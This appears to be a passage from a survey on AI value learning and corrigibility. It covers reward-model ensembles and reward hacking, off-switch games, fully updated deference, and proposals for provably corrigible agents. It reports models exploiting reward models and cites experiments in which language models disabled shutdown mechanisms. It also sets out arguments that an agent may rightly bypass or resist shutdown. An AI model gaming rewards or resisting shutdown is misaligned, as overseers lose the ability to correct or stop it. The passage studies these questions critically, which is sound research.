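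Merker and colleagues have the robot first sort the features of the task. An earlier method of theirs detects poorly taught features from variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies features that are probably irrelevant. The robot keeps its conclusions about the laptop, discards those about distance to people, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have weights near zero. The robot is then uncertain mainly about distance to people, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about that feature. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

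In simulations, the resulting reward functions scored 13.0 per cent higher than those of the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. In a study with 12 people, the corrected prior and the explanations each improved the learned rewards and worked especially well together. Participants found the questions easier to answer with explanations, though they did not clearly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

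That doubt matches a weakness in the method. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked early and then declined, because answers about one feature do not show how to weigh it against the others. The study also gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features, which a robot would normally have to work out.

Even with better questions, the learner still needs a behavioural model. If someone usually eats cake at lunch but calmly says they prefer salad, the learner has to decide whether to believe the words or the behaviour.

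### Ensembles of reward models

To choose good questions, a learner must estimate its own uncertainty, which is difficult for the large neural networks that score language models' answers. An ordinary reward model returns a score without any measure of uncertainty, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out. A predicted preference of 50 per cent can mean either that raters are evenly divided or that the model has too little data to predict which answer they prefer. Researchers commonly estimate the uncertainty that comes from limited data by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their predictions differ.

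In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons between summaries for people to label. The resulting reward model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, they trained another model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42. The higher figure explains about 13 per cent of the variation. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a preference a probability of 70 per cent, it was right about 70 per cent of the time. However, this calibration held only on average and did not show which predictions were likely to be wrong.

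Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had more success using ensembles to prevent over-optimisation. They let a large reward model play the part of the human raters, and trained five smaller ones on its choices. They then scored each answer by the average of the five, by the lowest of the five, or by

average score − λ × variance of the scores

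Using an ensemble to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the final result by about 30 per cent over a single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the improvement was about 75 per cent. The two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but averaging the models' scores did not prevent it when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for departing from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

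In this experiment, the large model's scores count as the truth, so an answer that the large model wrongly scores highly counts as good. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two reward models made from different language models scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

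Different starting models made ensembles more useful. With the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by each method beat the original model's summaries at these rates, according to a larger reward model:

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 per cent |
| Five reward models from one starting model | 87.3 per cent |
| Five reward models from five starting models | 90.0 per cent |

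The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons, so it may have had some of the same faults. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more over-optimisation.

### Errors that every member shares

Even the more varied ensembles failed to detect some of the ways a language model exploited them. In a task that called for helpful answers, about 8 per cent of the answers in the human data contained lists, but roughly half of the model's answers did after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, but when training rewarded factual accuracy instead, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the members gave these habits high scores, so disagreement between members did not reveal the problem.

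Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about answers close to the boundary between good and bad. Training can move a language model far from that boundary, to answers unlike any in the human data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Gleave and Irving had already suspected that ensemble members were too similar because they came from a single starting model.

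Disagreement between reward models can also overstate how uncertain the learner should be. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small scoring layers on one fixed language model with the same data, and found that the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. Some variation of this kind may be harmless, because two reward models can score a prompt's answers at different overall levels and still agree on how the answers compare. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a training term that pulls the scores of each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

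Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure the loss from shared errors. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this number of independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that, as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained model approaches the best policy for the biased average.

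Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives answers with lists one extra point. The scores are the same whether lists improve an answer by one point or every judge overrates them by one, but the best answer can depend on which explanation is true.

An ensemble cannot detect a wrong behavioural model either. If we trained a hundred Boltzmann learners on random resamples of the 1,000 lunches, their estimates would vary by about 0.07 around 0.85, and all of them would conclude that the person prefers cake. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which studies a robot's model of physical movement, points out that the spread between ensemble members in general reflects at most uncertainty about a model's parameters, not the inadequacy of the model itself. The members of that robot's ensemble also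 shared 89 per cent of their parameters.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian calculation for the final layer only. None was consistently best. The starting model mattered more than the method, and methods that kept it fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. For the two starting models whose calibration the paper examines in detail, predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. These results come from a fixed set of preference comparisons, so they do not show whether the estimates stay reliable once a language model has trained to raise its reward score.

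Better training data may improve calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that standard training treats a rater who is 51 per cent sure the same as one who is 99 per cent sure, and suggests recording how sure each rater is. This would not reveal errors that all raters or all judges share.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that developers need a separate measure of quality or further assumptions to deal with errors that all the judges share. Adding one stronger judge is not enough, because its own errors can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the others. Two extra measures would work if their errors were unrelated to each other and to those of the judges. On school mathematics problems, an exact check of the answer can serve as one of them, but their test on 80 pairs of answers produced no useful guarantee, and they estimate that about 100,000 pairs would be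 necessary. On open-ended prompts, which have no such check, the two extra judges they tried tended to rank answers in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

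## What an agent does with its uncertainty

An agent that infers someone's values usually ends up with several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. If it maximises expected reward, only the probability-weighted average of the candidates affects what it does, as with the lava weights in inverse reward design. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward function.

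Uncertainty does change behaviour if the agent is risk-averse, like the worst-case planner that avoided the lava. It also changes behaviour if the agent can ask, observe or accept a correction before it acts. Most research on the subject concerns this second case.

### Assistance games

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

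R(s, a_P, a_A; θ)

where s is the state, a_P and a_A are their two actions, and θ describes the person's goal. The person knows θ. The agent starts with a probability for each possible θ and can base its actions only on what has happened so far. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return.

Finding the best pair reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. An agent that solves this problem asks a question whenever the answer is worth more than the delay, without a separate rule for asking.

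In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not the best behaviour in an assistance game, where the person also gains by showing the agent what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong if the agent ignores this. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, the first shape needs a block at the side next, while the second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

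The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person acts as if alone would expect this move every time if the goal were the first shape, and half the time if it were the second. If it gave the first shape a probability of 0.3 beforehand, it now gives it

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × ½) ≈ 0.46

and completes the second shape. The person could not have prevented this, because a block on top would have pointed to the second shape even more strongly. The same happens whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for the right shape, however rational it takes the person to be.

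Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this by placing a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games this robot can identify the goal after one move, whatever it believed at the start. Earlier work had warned that such a robot may misread people who are not trying to inform it. They reply that the robot still responds more readily to what people do.

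*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that assistance games leave out the important difficulty that people are often unaware of some of their preferences. They may find it easier to reveal these preferences by choosing. If the person did know θ, the efficient solution would be to communicate it at the start, and both players could then plan with a known reward function.

### The off-switch game

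Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an assistance game to study whether an agent would let a person switch it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites experiments in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

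In the off-switch game, the agent is considering an action but does not know its value to the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or defer. If it defers, it announces the action and waits for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −20 to the person. The table compares an agent that is fairly unsure which it is with one that is more confident:

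| | Unsure agent | Surer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the action is worth 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the action is worth −20 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected value of acting | −2 | 7 |
| Value of switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of deferring to a faultless person | 6 | 9 |
| Expected value if the person judges correctly with probability q | 14q − 8 | 11q − 2 |
| Deferring is best if q is above | 0.57 | 0.82 |

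A faultless person allows the action exactly when it is good. An agent that defers to such a person gets the value of every good action and 0 in place of every bad one, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the agent gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure should therefore defer to a faultless person, although it gains less. In the table, the advantage of deferring over the next best option falls from 6 to 2.

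The result depends on the person's decision being related to the value of the action. If lightning triggered the switch instead of a person, the agent would learn nothing about that value by waiting, and either acting immediately or switching itself off would always be at least as good.

Whether an agent should defer also depends on the person's reliability. The more certain the agent is, the less it gains from a correct veto, so fewer wrong vetoes are enough to make deferring a bad choice. An agent that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never errs. False certainty is therefore dangerous, because the learner that mistakenly became sure that someone preferred cake would also have no reason to listen when they asked for salad.

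Sometimes a confident agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler cannot tell whether it is driving badly, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. Let q₁ be the probability that the person allows a good action and q₂ the probability that they stop a bad one. Then

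value of deferring = P(good) × q₁ × (average value if good) + P(bad) × (1 − q₂) × (average value if bad)

Of the two kinds of mistake, only needless vetoes give an agent that would otherwise act a reason to bypass the person. If the person stops every bad action but also 20 per cent of the good ones, deferring is worth 7.2 to the surer agent, barely more than acting. If they allow every good action but miss 20 per cent of the bad ones, deferring is worth 8.6. The agent loses nothing when the person misses a bad action, because it would have taken that action anyway.

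Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.1, this person allows the action about 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 10 and 12 per cent of the time if it is worth −20. Deferring is then worth about 3.4 to the unsure agent, which defers. It is worth 6.3 to the surer agent, which acts. If the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the general formula is

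gain from deferring = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the agent)

The slope is how much the probability of approval rises when the action becomes slightly more valuable. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the person's vetoes were unrelated to the action's value.

Making an agent more uncertain than its evidence justifies leads it to propose worse actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the game was most valuable to the person when the agent's uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened the agent's incentive to defer but lowered the game's value to the person, especially when the agent had more actions to choose from.

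### Errors in the agent's model

These calculations assume that the agent's candidate reward functions include the true one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli and colleagues, studies what happens when the agent's model has the wrong features. An agent whose model leaves out something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be. For example, an agent whose model omits money may treat each refusal of a taxi as a mistake. An agent whose model has irrelevant extra features is more obedient, because more explanations of an order remain possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. An agent with extra features still achieved more for the person than one that obeyed every order.

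They also propose a way to detect missing features. A robot that always uses the reward function that best explains the person's orders so far should nearly always obey the first order, because that order is its only evidence. If it would disobey the first order, it can conclude that its model is missing features and become more obedient.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programming error removes the agent's incentive to obey. In the off-switch example, suppose the programmers overlook the possible harm, so that the action is worth 10 under every candidate. The agent then learns nothing about the action's value from an order to stop. It can only interpret the order as a mistake, and it will bypass the person if it thinks they can make mistakes. The off switch therefore fails when the programmers' error is the reason the person needs it.

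*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagree about whether this kind of disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Milli and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. Carey is concerned with agents that have imperfect models, and argues for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. Checking that one small module works correctly would be easier than checking an entire prior and reward function. The test for missing features helps only with errors that show up in early orders, so it does not fully answer Carey's concern.

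### Agents that do not value learning

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might not defer even without a programming error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can prefer to avoid information, because it might mislead them. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also prefer to avoid it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly.

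Neth's second argument grants all of Good's assumptions. Suppose an assistant called Rob is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always says what she really prefers, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears it or because she is deceiving herself, asking is worth

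0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

So Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that learns the person's answer can still ignore it, whereas an agent that defers has to do what the person decides. At ε = 2 per cent, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice, but would book the hotel whatever she said.

One reply is that Rob is right to book, since a "no" from Alice is more likely to be an error than a real objection. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to write a correct reward function, and a correct prior may be just as hard to write.

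The threshold is so low here because Rob can lose at most 10 by booking, so asking is hardly worthwhile. Suppose an action is instead worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Its average value is −0.1, and deferring is worthwhile if the person is right slightly more than half the time. An agent can therefore be very confident that an action is good and still defer to an unreliable person, provided it gives disaster a high enough probability. If it thinks the disaster is ten times less likely, the person has to be right at least 91 per cent of the time. This supports Neth's view that deference depends on the details of the prior, particularly the probabilities the agent gives to rare disasters.

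### When neither side sees everything

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

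| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System is version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| System is version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always defers, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 by running the older code without deferring and deferring only when it has the newer code. No other pair of policies does as well, so the best agent sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person.

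Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, a better-informed person can get less deference. In a variant with three versions of the system, the agent always defers if the person doesn't know the exact version number, but acts alone on one type of code if the person does. This can happen because deferring also gives the person information. A person who knows the agent's policy can infer from the wait which code the agent has, and the agent can make this information more useful by waiting in fewer cases.

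In the example with two versions, if the agent can tell the person which code it has, the person can make the right decision in every case, and always deferring is worth 2. In general, the agent can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. This isn't guaranteed when communication is limited. Garber and colleagues show that allowing the agent one more possible message can turn an agent that always waits into one that almost never does. This is a concern for agents whose users see only a short summary of a long task.

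### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the action only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more from them and then decide for itself.

For example, suppose the unsure agent in the table could disable its off switch, watch the person for a while and learn for certain whether the action is good. If we ignore the delay, this plan is worth 6, the same as deferring to a faultless person. If the person judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth only 14 × 0.9 − 8 = 4.6, so the agent prefers to disable the switch and watch. Afterwards it has nothing left to learn from the person and no reason to defer. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that expects to reach this point also has a reason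 to resist being switched off now, because that would stop it from ever using what it expects to learn.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent believe it can learn nothing from the person's behaviour, because the agent would then have no reason to trust the person's decision about the off switch.

Defenders of the approach reply that such an agent may be right to resist shutdown. If its prior included the person's true reward function and it has interpreted the evidence correctly, it has learned what the person wants, and shutting it down would make the person worse off. They see the main danger as a bad prior, which is a separate problem from deference.

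Critics largely agree with this diagnosis but do not find it reassuring. They want an off switch because they expect the prior to be wrong or the evidence to be insufficient, and uncertainty about values does not protect against either. Observation cannot distinguish the grocery shopper from the walker, or a person's values from the opposite values combined with a perverse decision rule. Once an agent has used all the evidence, it acts on the average of the remaining candidates, weighted by a prior that no observation can correct, and so is in the same position as an agent that could never learn anything.

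A prior good enough to make the agent safe would also make the off switch less important. Designers with such a prior could let the system learn before giving it any power, and could inspect the values it had inferred.

The objection is strongest for an agent that has learned nearly all it can from the evidence. Before then, uncertainty still gives it good reasons to ask, and designers might improve their models of human decisions quickly enough to keep correcting the prior. A narrow learner might also infer what it means to remain under someone's control, which is a smaller task than inferring everything they value. But it would then defer because the person values control, and would keep deferring even when it was no longer uncertain.

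### An assistant trained in an assistance game

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny environments with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The house stands in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant both receive 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

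An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

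Their own method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network receives the history of the game and produces four outputs:

1. a probability for each action the assistant could take;
2. an estimate of the total future reward;
3. a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house;
4. a probability for each action the person could take next.

The assistant uses the last two outputs to simulate possible results of its actions and the first two to guide the search, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess, so it plans with an explicit estimate of what it does not know about the house. Once trained, it performed as well without the search.

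The method also needs a behavioural model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with the recordings. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, completing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25 per cent. Models that only imitated people were too slow, completing 8 to 10 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning completed 26 per cent, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

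They compared this assistant with one that imitated the recorded style of building whenever it was confident about the person's next action, and with another that was trained further on examples of expert help.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Actions by the simulated person | Helpfulness rating from real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 2.3 per cent | 240 | – |
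| Further trained on expert help | 2.9 per cent | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0 per cent | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and once under each of four conditions. Participants placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, when they broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, it removed the other wrong blocks.

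The study shows that an agent can act usefully on uncertainty about a very large number of goals. It did not test whether the assistant would accept shutdown, and it avoided the hardest problems of value learning. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior suited them, and the participants had a definite plan in front of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Since the judge would see the full task description, the assistant would gain nothing by making failed work look successful to the user. It would also have a reason to ask questions. But the designers would have to write the collection of tasks, which acts as the prior, and the assistant could still learn to exploit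 the judge's errors.

### Deference without uncertainty

Other proposals are meant to make agents accept shutdown whatever they believe about human values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes two older ones. Designers can adjust the reward so the agent is indifferent between continuing and being switched off, or build an agent that plans as if nobody would ever switch it off.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The agent receives five separate scores, in order of priority:

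1. waiting for the person's approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding effects that close off future options;
5. doing the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights so unequal that no gain on the task can make up for acting without approval. Suppose the surer agent from the off-switch game faces a person who judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 7 and deferring 4.6, so an ordinary agent would act. Now suppose a safety score with a weight of 30 gives 1 for deferring and −1 for acting without approval. Leaving the other safety scores aside, acting totals 7 − 30 = −23 and deferring totals 4.6 + 30 = 34.6, so this agent defers.

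Nayebi proves that in a one-step version of the game such an agent always waits when it can, no matter how unreliable the person is or what each side knows. The agent therefore avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found. But the car with the toddler would also wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, since an agent that always waits will still carry out harmful actions if the person approves them. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the person stops every action that looks worse than switching off, and that switching off does no harm on average.

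A real system would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi shows that the probability of a violation rises at most in proportion to the errors in learning and planning, and describes what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem. However, the learning error in this theorem is the largest error over all possible histories. A low average error in tests would therefore not guarantee a low probability of violation, just as it does not guarantee low regret for a learned reward function.

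Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, an agent that aims only to maximise the person's utility will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about that utility. A reward model that gives each answer a single score does not represent this uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that the agent must allow for gaps in people's preferences. The would-be emigrant, who could not rank freedom against security, may choose differently each time they face that choice. An agent that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for unreliability, and in the off-switch game the agent defers less to a person it considers less reliable. They therefore use several utility functions at once, so that the agent can treat two options as incomparable.

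However, they also rely on priority for the shutdown command itself. In their model, obeying it counts infinitely more than any other goal, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Nayebi gets the same effect with finite weights by limiting how much the task can be worth. The two arguments are compatible because the proof that uncertainty is necessary applies to agents whose only reason to defer is the person's utility, and Nayebi's agent has another reason.

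The proposals differ more in what the agent does before anyone gives it a command. Nayebi's agent asks for approval at every step. If an agent runs hundreds of commands, the person approving them may stop reading them. An agent that defers only when it is uncertain asks less often, but it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.
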